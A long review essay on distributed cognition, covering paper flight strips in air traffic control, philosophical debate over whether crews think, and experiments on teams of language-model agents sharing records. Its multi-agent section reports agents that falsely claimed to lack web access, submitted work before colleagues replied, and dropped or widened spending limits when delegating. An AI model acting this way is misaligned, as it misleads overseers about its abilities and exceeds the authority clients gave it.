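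A more basic weakness of the fieldwork is that Mackay never saw the Paris team work without strips. Controllers may write on strips often because they need to, or only because the rules require it. American controllers had to mark strips partly to keep a legal record, although computers had since taken over most of the record-keeping.

Durso, Batsakes and colleagues (2001), in *When and Why Do Controllers Mark Flight Progress Strips?*, tried to separate habit from need by observing controllers as they handled live traffic. The observers, who were experienced controllers themselves, recorded strip use for about 220 hours at five American centres. Every ten minutes, on average, the controllers made 2.8 marks about radar or radio contact with an aircraft and moved or pointed to a strip 2.6 times. They made only 0.8 marks recording a new instruction to a pilot, such as a change of altitude. Yet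 ten controllers who rated the importance of each use rated recording instructions high and the two most common activities low.

The low rating for moving and pointing is evidence against Mackay's view that handling strips is especially valuable, though she could reply that skilled people often overlook what they do automatically. The researchers also asked 186 controllers about a particular mark or action, and 84 percent said it did more than satisfy a rule. They most often said it helped with memory and communication. Their answers deserve some weight, but controllers can be wrong about their own work, as the stopwatch measurements in Atlanta showed.

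Francis Durso worked on both sides of the disagreement between observers and experimenters. He was one of three psychologists who published jointly as "O. U. Vortac", and he had helped to run the short simulations that he criticized. Durso, Batsakes and colleagues (2004) reported the live observations more fully in *The Use of Flight Progress Strips While Working Live Traffic*. They found that strip use was mostly similar across situations, but that some uses depended on the sector's altitude, the number of staff and how a team cooperated. An experiment with one controller in one sector can't capture that variation.

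The experiments are good evidence that a single controller with radar and a working computer can do the job, including keeping track of traffic, without paper strips for half an hour. The fieldwork gives good reason to expect trouble in other situations, such as a computer failure or a change of shift, but it can't show how serious the trouble would be. To find out, researchers could let whole teams practise without strips for several weeks and then stage such events in a simulator. The practice matters because 25 minutes is too short for people either to invent good substitutes or to become careless.

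### Electronic strips in service

Mackay proposed keeping the paper strips and connecting them to the computer, so that controllers could still write on them and slide them around while the computer captured the information. Air traffic services have mostly chosen to put strips on screens instead. Electronic strips are now going into American airport towers. AVweb's *Electronic Flight Strips Introduced at DCA Tower* reports that they were in development for decades before these towers began using them routinely, mostly in the early 2020s.

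In February 2026, Reagan National in Washington was one of 15 American airports with electronic flight strips, according to the FAA. Dayton became the 20th in August (FAA, *Electronic Flight Strips Now In 20th Air Traffic Control Tower*, 2026). The FAA plans to reach 89 by the end of 2028, which would mean converting about two and a half towers a month, roughly three times the rate between February and August.

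The makers seem to have avoided the fault that led Maastricht's controllers to ignore their screens. A representative told FedScoop in July 2026 that controllers like the display because they can drag items where they want them. The screen is mostly grey, so anything red stands out. These claims come from the supplier. In its announcement about Dayton, the FAA credits electronic strips with greater safety and efficiency but gives no measurements of either.

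The earlier experiments can't fill this gap because they all tested en route control, not tower work. Tower controllers pass a single strip from one position to the next, which shows who is responsible for the aircraft, and the electronic version has to make this equally clear. The FAA could check this by counting how often controllers have to ask each other who has a flight, before and after each tower switches to electronic strips.

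The centre where Mackay followed team 9-West has since replaced its whole control system with 4-FLIGHT, which first went into service at Reims in June 2022, according to France's air navigation service (DSNA, 2022). The French Senate found that the programme was ten years late and had doubled in cost. Before live trials at the Paris centre in early 2024, Service de l'Information Aéronautique's *Live Trial of the New ATM System 4-FLIGHT* (2023) warned airlines of reduced capacity and delays, with special attention to ski weekends.

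Athis-Mons then changed over in stages. On a schedule set out by Service de l'Information Aéronautique (2024), it used 4-FLIGHT from 5 November 2024, went back to the old system on 11 December, and returned to 4-FLIGHT on 7 January 2025. This sequence allows two comparisons between old and new, but no count of delays or errors from those weeks could isolate the effect of changing the strips, because the whole system changed at once. The centre also adjusted how much traffic it accepted to keep flights safe, so if controllers made no more mistakes than before, the lighter traffic could be the reason.

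## Does the crew as a whole think, or only the people in it?

Taking away a controller's paper strips can show how much the work depends on them. It can't show whether the strips were part of the controller's thinking or only something the controller thought with, and philosophers still disagree about that. The argument tends to mix up three claims:

| Claim | What it means on the *Palau* |
|---|---|
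| People think with the help of tools | The plotter finds the position by drawing, and would have to think quite differently without a chart |
| Some thinking extends beyond the skull | The drawing is itself part of the plotter's thinking |
| A crew and its tools form a cognitive system | The team as a whole perceives, remembers and works out the position |

Almost everyone accepts that people think with tools. Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that thinking can also extend beyond the skull. They said that a process that would count as thinking inside the head should also count outside it. Their cases centre on one person. Blomberg, in *Do socio-technical systems cognise?*, points out that Hutchins goes further, because a navigation team has no single person at its centre. In his book, Hutchins attributes perception, memory and even confirmation bias to the team itself.

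The two bolder claims, that a group can think and that a person's mind can extend into tools, are independent. Several people might do all their thinking inside their own heads and still make up a larger system that thinks. Someone who counts a notebook as part of its owner's memory can also deny that a ship's bridge remembers anything.

### What the evidence needs

We can explain most of what Hutchins found by claiming only that people think with tools. The bearing log, for example, saves the plotter from having to remember numbers, whether or not the log is part of anyone's mind. The philosopher Robert Rupert, whose work Blomberg discusses, argues more generally that thinking can depend heavily on things outside the head without taking place there.

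Hutchins's best argument that the crew itself thinks concerns its organisation. Vaesen, in *Giere's (in)appropriation of distributed cognition*, quotes Hutchins's claim that groups have cognitive properties that nobody could predict from those of their members. The three-person model of group opinion fits this description, since the same three people all end up right or all end up wrong depending on when they start talking. But anyone who knows their opinions and how they influence one another can calculate the result. A traffic jam also depends on how drivers affect one another, so such dependence isn't enough to make something a thinker.

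When colleagues asked Hutchins whether he was using the language of the mind metaphorically, he replied, "It's not a metaphorical extension at all." He also argued from history that people modeled the computer on social systems that process symbols, and that psychologists then described the mind in terms of the computer. So he thought the language fit a navigation team better than a brain. If he is right, the team literally computes, but to conclude from this that it also thinks, we must assume that thinking is nothing more than computing.

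### Leaving out the cognitive words

The sociologist Graham Button thinks one could remove the cognitive vocabulary from Hutchins's descriptions and lose nothing. He returned to the subject in *Against "distributed cognition"* (2008), which a blog post, *as against distributed cognition or* (2016), quotes at some length. Button was already sceptical of explaining what people do by processes in their heads, and he thought it a further mistake to extend such explanations to the world outside. He argues that we can tell somebody is in pain from the circumstances and how they act, without access to the sensation, and that researchers should similarly explain how people organise their work by looking at the work itself.

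Speed bugs, the sliding markers on airspeed dials, offer a way to test whether the crew as a whole thinks. Their use can be described without attributing thought to the whole crew. Pilots copy speeds from a card by sliding the bugs along their dials, and change the shape of the wings when the needle nears the right bug. This description is still enough to predict that comparing the two dials won't expose a wrong card, and that pilots could no longer use the salmon bug to check the five-knot limit if it were narrower.

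Other predictions need some psychology, such as Hutchins's view that pilots notice a change of speed more easily on a round dial than on a tape, or that the speed bugs leave them with less to remember. But these are claims about individual pilots, and a psychologist could make them without the idea of distributed cognition.

The plain version also makes it harder to compare workplaces. With the words "representation" and "medium", a researcher can compare a speed bug with a bearing log or a reactor operator's graph by asking how long each lasts, who can see it and what might disturb it. A designer who wants to move landing speeds onto a computer page should ask the same questions. But no prediction or advice seems to depend on the claim that the cockpit itself remembers.

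Heath and Luff's warning about private screens doesn't depend on any such statement and supports Button on this point. Blomberg notes that Heath and Luff worked in ethnomethodology, a branch of sociology that Button also draws on. It studies how people make their actions orderly and understandable to one another.

Button is less convincing when he treats the brain as outside the setting, because, as the blog post argues, the brain is part of the situation too. A description of the bridge's social order won't explain why a tired navigator multiplies when he should divide. Bazerman read Hutchins's book in almost the opposite way from Button, as a correction of cognitive science, which had modelled the symbols people invented rather than how they think. The book supports both readings, because Hutchins wanted to reform cognitive science but kept its idea that cognition is computation.

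### Is there a mark of real thinking?

The philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa accept that a navigation team computes but deny that it thinks. In *The bounds of cognition* (2001), they allow that thinking could happen outside the head, but argue that nobody has made a good case that it already does. They propose that thinking involves *nonderived content*, which means that a thought is about something without anyone having agreed that it should be. The plotter's thought about the lighthouse has such content, while a pencil line stands for a direction only because navigators treat it that way.

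Adams and Aizawa also point to psychological laws of perception and memory. Under Weber's law, for example, the smallest difference a person can notice grows in proportion to the size of what they are comparing. Tools don't generally follow such laws. A pilot may confuse tonight's landing speed with last night's, but a marker set at 128 knots stays there until somebody moves it.

One could reply that this second test favours human brains, since a creature with a perfect memory would fail it. Adams and Aizawa concede in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* that psychology has no well-established theory of what makes a process cognitive, so their objection can't prove that crews don't think. It does show that Hutchins's side still has something to prove. A crew includes people whose thoughts pass both tests, but that doesn't show that the crew itself thinks, because a whole can lack properties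 that its parts have.

*25 theses against cognitivism* (2008) makes a more sweeping objection, that words such as "remember" apply to a person and not to any part of one. On this view, the pilots remember the landing speeds, and neither their brains nor the cockpit does.

Blomberg tentatively suggests that a crew would be a better candidate for thinking as a whole if it worked with representations that mean nothing to any of its members. Suppose the recorder spoke faster whenever unplotted bearings piled up in the log, the bearing takers responded by choosing easier landmarks, and none of them realised they were doing so. The recorder's pace would then represent the backlog for the team, though nobody would read it that way. Hutchins traced spoken bearings, log entries and pencil lines, all of which somebody understood. His recordings may also contain signals that nobody understood, but he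 wasn't looking for them.

### Where would the thinker end?

If a crew is a cognitive system, we should be able to say what belongs to it. Hutchins draws the boundary where little information flows across it. A sailor at the telescopic sight looks at the landmark, the hairline and the scale together, so all three belong to one system while the sailor takes the bearing.

Blomberg applies this rule to the whole team and concludes that the team is not a single system. A bearing in whole degrees is one of 360 numbers, or about 8.5 bits of information. Three bearings come to about 25 bits, roughly as much as three characters of ordinary computer text, and that is nearly all the plotter needs from the bearing takers for one fix. The rule therefore seems to separate the sailors and their sights from the plotter and the chart. Clark rejects the rule and asks instead whether people's skills have developed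 to rely on outside information arriving at the right moment. A team that has practised together for months might well pass that test.

The philosopher Ronald Giere draws the boundary of the cognitive system differently. In *Scientific Cognition as Distributed Cognition*, he considers a particle accelerator in Indiana that runs on electricity from western coal. He includes the person who keeps the beam steady, because this work affects the quality of the data, but not the coal mines, which only let the machine run. Applied to the *Palau*, this rule sensibly includes the gyrocompass and excludes the fuel. But it also seems to include the surveyors who measured the coast, since their accuracy affects every fix, even though some of them died long before the ship sailed.

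Harris, writing about aviation, lets the analyst choose the system's boundary to suit what is being studied. The system can be a pilot with an instrument, a whole cockpit or an airline, each nested within the next. This is a practical way to plan research, but it counts against the idea that the crew is a thinker in its own right, because a thinker such as a pilot stays the same whatever question the researcher asks.

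### Who knows where the ship is?

Giere accepts more of Hutchins's view than Adams and Aizawa do. He agrees that part of the calculation takes place on the chart, and calls the team and its instruments a cognitive system. He thinks scientists may define "cognition" as they find useful, because it is mainly a specialist's word. But he attributes knowledge only to people, so he holds that the plotter and perhaps one or two others know the ship's position, but the chart and the team as a whole don't. In *The Role of Agency in Distributed Cognitive Systems*, he also argues that people are the only sources of agency in such systems.

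Vaesen objects that this compromise fails. Giere's favourite example is the Hubble Space Telescope, which captures data, sends them to Earth and turns them into images, from which an astronomer draws a conclusion. If only the astronomer can know anything, all the knowledge arises in the last step. The telescope merely supplies evidence to a person who thinks, which is the traditional picture Giere wanted to replace. Giere replies that he never accepted that people and instruments must count as equals. In *Distributed Cognition as Human Centered although not Human Bound*, he describes scientific cognition as centred on people but not confined to them.

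Vaesen's objection is weaker aboard a ship. He himself notes that Hutchins and others developed the approach to study thinking that guides action, such as steering into port, rather than abstract knowledge. A navigation team has to get the ship through safely as well as produce a belief in the plotter's head.

The collision of the *John S. McCain* is a good reason to keep Giere's distinction. The lee helmsman's screen showed that the two propeller shafts were working separately, but nobody on the bridge realised it. Saying that the bridge as a whole knew would hide the gap between what the screen showed and what people knew, which the investigators needed to find.

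### How Hutchins changed his account

Hutchins later found a different fault with his book, which had argued that psychologists mistook the abilities of people working with tools and colleagues for abilities inside the head. He came to think its account of how those abilities arise was "profoundly incomplete" because it left out the body. He describes a biologist who lays her hand on a diagram of a molecule, then lifts her hand and moves her fingers to show two ways the molecule might change shape. Hutchins treats these movements as part of her reasoning, rather than as signs of reasoning inside her head. A researcher could test whether she reasons less well with her hands still. If she did, that would show that the movements help, but Adams and Aizawa could still say that the thinking itself was in her head.

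In 2013, Hutchins turned from single crews to what he calls *cultural-cognitive ecosystems*, networks of habits, tools and ways of speaking that support one another. For example, a queue records the order in which people arrived, so nobody has to remember it. People read a queue by following an imagined path along it, and he thinks they use much the same skill to read a list or a route on a chart.

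In one example from a Boeing 787 simulator, both pilots wore eye trackers. The first officer named the point after HELNS on the route, and his eyes moved along the printed route from HELNS to that point. Meanwhile, the captain looked at the blank space on the computer where the next name would go. Eye tracking gives firmer evidence of how two pilots coordinate than an observer's reading of a glance, though it can't record what either pilot was thinking.

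Hutchins offers his ideas about ecosystems as conjectures and hopes that researchers will turn them into testable hypotheses. One conjecture is that a practice lasts longer when it is tied to many other practices. If so, paper flight strips, which controllers use in handovers and to signal urgency to a colleague, should be harder to replace than private notepads.

If distributed cognition is a way of looking at all thinking, as Hutchins held by 2013, an airport queue counts as a cognitive system almost as easily as an airliner's crew does. This view is easier to defend than his earlier insistence that he was speaking literally about a ship's crew, but we learn less about crews from it.

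### What designers can leave undecided

Blomberg sees no problem with designers tracing information through a workplace, whatever they believe about minds. *Is situation awareness all in the mind?* concludes that looking at people and equipment together most fully explains situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is going on around them. If investigators had tested only the sailors on the *McCain*, they would have found several mistaken people. By including the consoles, they could also find that a screen had displayed the right information where others were unlikely to see it. They could make both findings without assuming that the ship was aware of anything.

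The stronger language could even mislead people who design crew training. If an airline took "the cockpit remembers its speeds" to mean that pilots needn't remember them, it might spend less time teaching crews what speeds to expect. Those crews would be less prepared if the displays failed, as they did on Air France 447.

### Who is responsible?

Some philosophers and social scientists think that people and tools that act together should also share responsibility. In *Beyond the skin bag*, Hanson (2009) imagines two murderers. One lures the victim into the street, and the other runs him down with a car. Hanson accepts that the car has no awareness or choice, and doesn't hold it responsible by itself. But he argues that nobody can be responsible for running someone down unless it has happened, and that the people and the car did it together. He concludes that moral responsibility belongs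 to the whole combination.

Giere (2008) replied to an earlier version of this argument in *Human moral responsibility is moral responsibility enough*. He says an object can be necessary for a result without being morally responsible for it. Hanson answers that people's contributions may be impossible to separate from those of a computer that learns. This may make it hard to decide how much to blame each person, but it doesn't give the computer the awareness or choice that Hanson says responsibility requires.

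Hanson also argues that his view explains why a woman has more responsibility driving a car than riding a bicycle, and far more as a president who can order a nuclear attack. The woman is the same in each case, so he thinks the difference must lie in the combination of woman and machine. A simpler explanation is that she can do more harm and so has to take more care.

Studying how information moves through a crew can still help us judge its members fairly. The *McCain*'s helmsman was mistaken when he reported a loss of steering, but what we can reasonably expect of him depends on what his screen showed, how much training he had and whether he had time to look. Similar questions apply to people who weren't on the bridge, including those who approved the consoles and those who let sailors use them after so little instruction. An organisation can be responsible too. Hanson mentions that courts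 fine and sometimes dissolve companies, but they can do so without deciding whether a company has a mind.

Hanson counts the people involved as parts of the responsible whole, so he doesn't excuse them. But an inquiry also has to decide what each of them should have done differently, and assigning responsibility to the whole doesn't settle that.

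## What have experiments with teams of language models shown about shared records?

What we can reasonably expect of a crew member depends on the information they received, and the same is true of a language model working on part of a task. Researchers can study this more easily with models than on a ship, because they can run the same team hundreds of times, change only how its members share information, and read every message. Most of the experiments use *agents*, language models that work in steps and can use tools such as a web search or a file editor.

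### One agent or several?

A team of agents usually does more computing than a single agent, and this alone may explain a better result. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) controlled for this by giving one agent and four kinds of team the same tools, instructions and total allowance of *tokens*, the words and parts of words that models read and write. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of task.

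In the simplest team, the agents worked separately and the system joined their answers together without comparing them. In another, a coordinating agent divided up the work and checked the results. The average success rates, in percent, were:

| Task | One agent | Separate agents | Agents with a coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35 | 55 | 63 |
| Research on the web | 32 | 21 | 32 |
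| Office work | 63 | 56 | 62 |
| Making objects in the game Minecraft | 57 | 17 | 28 |
| Fixing software | 52 | 44 | 51 |
| Command-line tasks | 34 | 35 | 28 |

Teams helped most with financial analysis, because the work divides naturally. One agent can read news about regulation while another reads company filings and a third looks at the effects on the business. In Minecraft, each step depends on the one before. A single agent made a stone wall by looking up the recipe, moving the stone into place and crafting the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although looking up the recipe took no time and every agent could already see the inventory. Only the third agent did necessary work, and the messages used up tokens that the team needed for reasoning.

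Kim, Gu and colleagues estimate that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45 percent of the time. The rule held for 15 of the 16 combinations of model and task in the last two rows of the table. But agents that debated with one another scored 66 percent on the office work, slightly better than the single agent. The evidence for an exact threshold is also weaker than it looks, because the part of the statistical model that produces it was no longer significant when the researchers allowed for having only six kinds of task.

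They also report that separate agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for a team with a coordinator. These numbers estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused, not how many more answers were wrong. Counted by failed tasks, the teams made roughly 1.1 to 1.3 times as many errors as a single agent.

With Gemini 2.0 Flash, team performance peaked at seven agents and then fell. In experiments on building applications, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents, though the total kept rising. Tokens per agent is an odd measure of efficiency. If one agent needs 100,000 tokens and eight agents need 50,000 each, the figure per agent halves while the total quadruples.

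In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) compared one agent with five team designs on questions that require several facts, as when a model must name the river that runs through the town where a company's founder was born. They used versions of Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemini, and capped the tokens each arrangement could use for reasoning. With 1,000 tokens, the single agent answered 41.8 percent of the questions correctly on average, and the teams between 33.3 and 38.8 percent. With 10,000 tokens, the best team almost matched the single agent, with 42.3 percent against 42.6. Most of the teams did better than the single agent only with 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning.

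Part of the explanation is mathematical. Let *C* be everything the single agent can read, *M* a message that a team member writes from it, and *Y* the right answer. If *I* measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, then

*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*)

A message contains at most as much information about the answer as the material it came from, and it may leave out relevant facts. If a summary gives a singer's year of birth but omits the birthplace, nobody can recover the birthplace from the summary alone.

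The inequality describes an ideal reader, but real models read imperfectly. Tran and Kiela tested this by replacing some of the tokens in the material given to a Qwen model with random ones. The single agent was still ahead when 30 percent were replaced, but a team that worked through the question in steps did clearly better when 70 percent were replaced. Similarly, the three digits of a bearing contain much less information than a sailor's view of the harbour, but the plotter can use them at once.

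The comparison also assumes that one agent can read everything. That isn't possible when the material doesn't fit in one context window, or when the designer can't show one firm's confidential papers to another.

### What gets lost between agents

In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much worse language models do when information is split between them. They made 32 kinds of puzzle that a single model could usually solve when it had all the facts. Then they divided the facts between two copies of the same model, which could exchange messages up to 50 times before answering. Of the 11 models tested, the weakest ones solved roughly half as many puzzles as before, and even the strongest solved fewer.

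Performance suffered most on spatial puzzles. Suppose two agents each have half of a map. If one counts the rows from the top and the other from the bottom, "row 2" means a different place to each of them, and that one misunderstanding can make the whole route wrong.

The pairs that failed were more likely than the pairs that succeeded to state facts that appeared in neither half of the puzzle, to not ask each other for missing facts, to answer without first combining the two halves, and to accept an answer without working it out again. The best single predictor of a pair's losses was whether either member wrote a message listing facts from both halves before the decisive step. Such a message resembles the chart on the *Palau*, where bearings from the two sides of the ship first come together.

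Adding instructions against all four habits recovered about 38 percent of the loss, give or take 14 points. When Sun and colleagues left out the instruction to combine the facts in a message, the agents still recovered 36 percent, but without the instruction to recompute the answer, they recovered only 10 percent. The combined message may therefore be more a sign that two agents already understand each other than a cause of their success. The other three instructions may also have led the agents to combine the facts anyway.

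Giving a weak model a stronger partner raised the pair's score considerably. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.87 out of 1 on average, and two copies of the much weaker GPT-4.1 nano scored 0.35. A mixed pair scored 0.73, well above the midpoint of 0.61. These were all artificial puzzles for two agents, so the losses in a larger team doing ordinary work could be quite different.

Studies that count failures in existing systems, however, suggest that poor sharing of information is rarely the problem. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, examined 1,642 records of runs from seven systems and sorted the failures into 14 kinds. Agents withholding information accounted for 0.85 percent of the failures, agents ignoring what another agent had told them for 1.9 percent, and lost context for 2.8 percent, which together come to less than 6 percent. *Understanding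 Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) examined 3,211 failed runs and also found that poor sharing of information was among the rarest of its 26 labels.

Such counts depend on how people label a failure. If one agent never asks for a fact, another never offers it and neither checks the answer, an annotator could reasonably blame any of these three omissions. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three trained annotators used a simplified version of the scheme from Cemri and colleagues. Their agreement on the main category of each failure was 0.62, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

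The failure counts also depend on how much the agents have to tell one another. Agents that read the same files can't withhold much from one another. Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, note that earlier studies of failure assumed a shared workspace, a single coordinator or a single client. Splitting the facts among agents can therefore hurt a team's performance even if most failures in existing systems have other causes.

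A single agent can lose track of information too, and a team can do so less often if a coordinator combines its members' work. Kim, Gu and colleagues measured how often agents failed to use something they needed from earlier in the task. They found a rate of 16 to 25 percent for single agents, 24 percent for agents working separately, and 8 percent for teams with a coordinator.

### Agents with private files

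Shekkizhar and colleagues studied more than 2,500 runs in which agents had private files, no shared storage, and tasks that none of them could finish alone. The agents ran on 2026 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, and worked through 488 scenarios in areas such as law, computer security and contract negotiation.

Agents often failed to ask for what they needed. One agent working on an antitrust case listed an expert's report as missing, although another agent had it and nobody had asked for it. All the agents could look up who else was available, but whether they made contact depended mostly on whether their instructions named the missing documents. Lead agents also routinely submitted the final work before their colleagues had replied, and did so more often in larger teams.

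Shekkizhar and colleagues found no case of an agent checking a colleague's factual claim against a source. One agent could have fetched web pages with a script, but reported that it had no web access because its browser tool was off. When a false report like this spread through a team, the other agents accepted it and stopped trying. The crew of the *John S. McCain* did much the same when they accepted that the steering had failed.

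The absence of checks in 2,500 runs doesn't measure how ready the agents were to check, because in some scenarios only one agent could browse the web and the others had no access to the evidence. Some agents also had opposing interests, as a buyer and a seller do. The results therefore apply less directly to a team that serves one client and shares its files.

### Does a shared store help?

Giving agents a shared record doesn't ensure that they enter what they know correctly. In the runs that Shekkizhar and colleagues studied, an agent could state a fact in a message and still leave it out of the record it filed. In one security case, an agent named the right computer in the text of its report but entered a decoy in the field that mattered. Agents that succeeded sometimes sent each other the exact wording they were about to file, which works like a pilot's read-back.

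Kim, He and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Transactive Memory*, tested a store that many agents share across different tasks. The term "transactive memory" comes from the psychologist Daniel Wegner, who described how members of a group remember different things and know how to find what the others remember. The store holds recordings of what agents saw and did on websites or in a simulated house that they explored through text.

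After an agent completes a task, the system cuts the recording into short pieces. Each piece has a label made from the task, the agent's last few steps and what it could see at that moment. The piece itself records what the agent did next.

Suppose another agent has to put a clean mug on a desk and is at the sink with a dirty one. The system converts its task, recent steps and current view into a list of numbers and searches for labels with similar numbers. It might find a recording of an agent at a sink with a dirty plate and return the steps that followed: wash the plate, go to the table and put the plate down. The agent with the mug can then adapt these steps.

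A second program can reorder the results, since a piece from a similar situation isn't always useful. To train it, the researchers had an agent attempt a task without help, then restarted the agent from a random point in that attempt with one of the retrieved pieces. If the agent had failed alone and now succeeded, the piece counted as helpful. The program also takes into account which agent made the recording and which agent would use it, so it can learn whose recordings tend to help.

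The researchers filled the store with recordings from more than 30 agents, then tested 34 agents on 274 household tasks and 88 web tasks that were not in the store. Agents succeeded more often and took fewer steps when they had the store. Both weak and strong agents benefited, and the benefit increased as the store grew.

This is a proper test of removing the store, because the same agents did the tasks with and without it. Some of the gain may come from familiarity, since the test tasks could take place in houses with similar layouts or on the same websites as the recordings. The store also had an advantage over ordinary records, because these benchmarks show whether each attempt succeeded and the system could save only the successes. A firm that used agents to draft legal advice, by contrast, might not learn for years which drafts were wrong.

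A store that contains mistakes would be a harder test. Tran and Kiela's experiment gives some idea of what to expect. When they corrupted the material with random tokens, both the single agent and the team did worse as the damage increased. But random tokens are easy to spot, so a believable wrong number, like a bearing of 070 in place of 060, is more dangerous.

The recordings also differ from a bearing log because they show how other agents dealt with similar situations, rather than where the ship is now. They are closer to the printed speed cards in a cockpit, which somebody prepared before the flight. This store's success is therefore good evidence for sharing experience, but weaker evidence that agents working on the same job benefit from a common record of its progress.

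### How much of the theory is analogy?

Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, a review of the field, offer a general explanation of why outside records should help a model. They start from Norman's version of the idea that tools change a task rather than amplify an ability. A shopping list, for example, lets people recognise items instead of recalling them. Zhou and colleagues think the same idea explains much of the recent progress with agents, and apply it to three kinds of structure outside the model:

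| Structure | What the model would otherwise do | What it can do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Memory store | Recall earlier facts | Look them up |
| Written skills | Improvise a procedure each time | Put together tested steps |
| Protocols, or agreed forms of message | Work out how to communicate as it goes | Follow a fixed structure |

They call the software that runs the model and connects these parts the *harness*. They also borrow from distributed cognition the practical idea that the boundary between an agent and its surroundings is a design choice, but leave aside the philosophical question of where thinking takes place.

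The review compares these structures with speech, writing and printing, which moved human knowledge out of people's heads. This analogy can't show that any particular store or protocol works. The claim about memory has experimental support from the shared store of Kim, He and colleagues. The claim about protocols looks weaker, because the agents that lost facts between a message and a record communicated through a standard set of message tools. A fixed structure makes a message easier to read but doesn't ensure that an agent copies the right fact into the right field.

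Zhou and colleagues also write in their review that many of the largest gains in reliability came from changing the model's surroundings rather than the model. They base this claim on how practical systems have developed. Researchers could measure it, for example by comparing an older model in a new harness with a newer model in an old one on the same tasks.

### When one worker takes over from another

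When a long task doesn't fit in one context window, a second agent has to continue from what the first one left. In the late 2010s, before models were capable enough for this, the research organisation Ought tried a similar arrangement with people. Programmers took turns of about ten minutes on a problem, so each had to rely on the previous programmer's code and notes.

Tran and Kiela tested a short relay of this kind, among other team designs. A planner split the question into steps, each worker passed a message to the next, and a final agent wrote the answer. The relay scored 3.9 percentage points lower than the single agent with 1,000 tokens for reasoning and also with 10,000, which suggests that the gap wasn't simply due to too few tokens. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, though, the relay did almost as well as the single agent on one of the two sets of questions.

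The agents' written reasoning shows one way a relay goes wrong. In 124 cases, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered correctly as a single agent but not as a relay. In 23 of these (19 percent), the right answer appeared in the relay's reasoning but dropped out before the end. The single agent lost a right answer in the same way in 9 of the 72 cases (13 percent) where only the relay succeeded. Handovers may make this mistake more common, but the difference is too small to be sure with so few cases.

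Confidence can also grow as work passes from one agent to the next. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting team in which the later agents gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. This is a single case, so it can't show how often the problem occurs. A wrong speed card can mislead an airline crew in the same way.

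Shekkizhar and colleagues found that agents often dropped, narrowed or widened the limits on a job when they passed part of it on. Suppose a client tells an agent to renew a contract for at most $5,000 and to ask before signing. If that agent tells a second agent only to negotiate a renewal, the second may do its part well and still commit the client to $6,000. Final records could also lose the link between an action and the instruction that authorised it, so a later reader couldn't tell that the limit had existed.

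The review by Zhou and colleagues gives an illustrative example, not an experiment, in which an agent adds a feature to a large piece of software using a lasting memory of the project, written conventions and a harness that runs the steps in order and checks the results. Researchers could test how much the notes matter by stopping agents halfway through a long job and having new ones finish it, some with the notes and some with only the unfinished work. They could also plant a mistake in the notes to see whether a new agent checks them against the work itself.

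### Seeing one another's answers

A shared record can also make its readers' answers more alike. In Hutchins's simulation, members who communicated intensively from the start could all adopt the same wrong view. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* describes a similar result in another forecasting case, where agents criticised one another's estimates and the one with the better minority view yielded to the majority.

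Kim, Gu and colleagues varied how much agents saw of each other's work and measured how similar their outputs were, with higher scores meaning more alike. Agents that debated scored 0.50 and agents that saw none of each other's work scored 0.48, so most of the similarity can't have come from conformity. It more likely arose because the agents were copies of one model with the same task, which makes common-cause errors hard to avoid even when agents work separately. Agents with a coordinator scored 0.41, probably because the coordinator gave them different jobs.

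Teams with very similar outputs succeeded slightly less often. The correlation was −0.14, so similarity accounts for about 2 percent of the variation in success. The similarity measure also doesn't distinguish agents that agreed on a right answer from agents that copied a wrong one.

Debate didn't do obvious harm in Tran and Kiela's experiments. In the debate design, two agents answered separately and criticised each other's answers, then a third agent decided. In another design, several agents answered without discussion and a judge picked the best answer. When the agents shared 1,000 tokens, the debaters scored 38.8 percent and the separate agents 33.3 percent. With 10,000 tokens, both scored 42 percent. The separate agents probably did worse with 1,000 tokens because more of them had to share the limit.

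The debaters committed to an answer before they saw each other's, so this doesn't test what happens when agents read a colleague's conclusion first. To measure conformity, researchers could record each agent's answer before and after it sees the others', and separately count the changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right. They could also give some teams a shared record of only the evidence, and others a record that includes conclusions, to test whether agents can pool their knowledge without copying each other's answers.

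## How could work be organised for language models that each see only a part?

Researchers have tried only some of the crews' arrangements on language models, so a designer who borrows the others can only infer that they would work. A constructed example helps to distinguish the tested arrangements from the untested ones. A machinery maker wants to check a 900-page sales contract before signing it, and divides it among 30 bounded-context workers, copies of one model that each read only 30 pages. A clause on page 700 requires the buyer to pay within 30 days of Delivery. Worker 24, which reads pages 691 to 720, finds nothing wrong with it. But page 12, which only worker 1 reads, defines Delivery as the buyer's written acceptance of the goods, so the buyer could avoid paying by never signing an acceptance.

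People who build such systems know about this problem. *SPD-RAG* (2026) follows earlier work in distinguishing parts of a document that depend on one another, as they do here, from parts that contradict one another. *Better Call CLAUSE* (2025), a test of models' legal reasoning, includes contracts whose parts define a key term inconsistently.

### Why not give one model the whole contract?

One model could hold the whole contract. Google equates a million tokens with up to 1,500 pages, according to *Users say Gemini starts forgetting long before it's supposed to* (Simons, 2026). At that rate the contract is about 600,000 tokens, and several current models have context windows of a million tokens.

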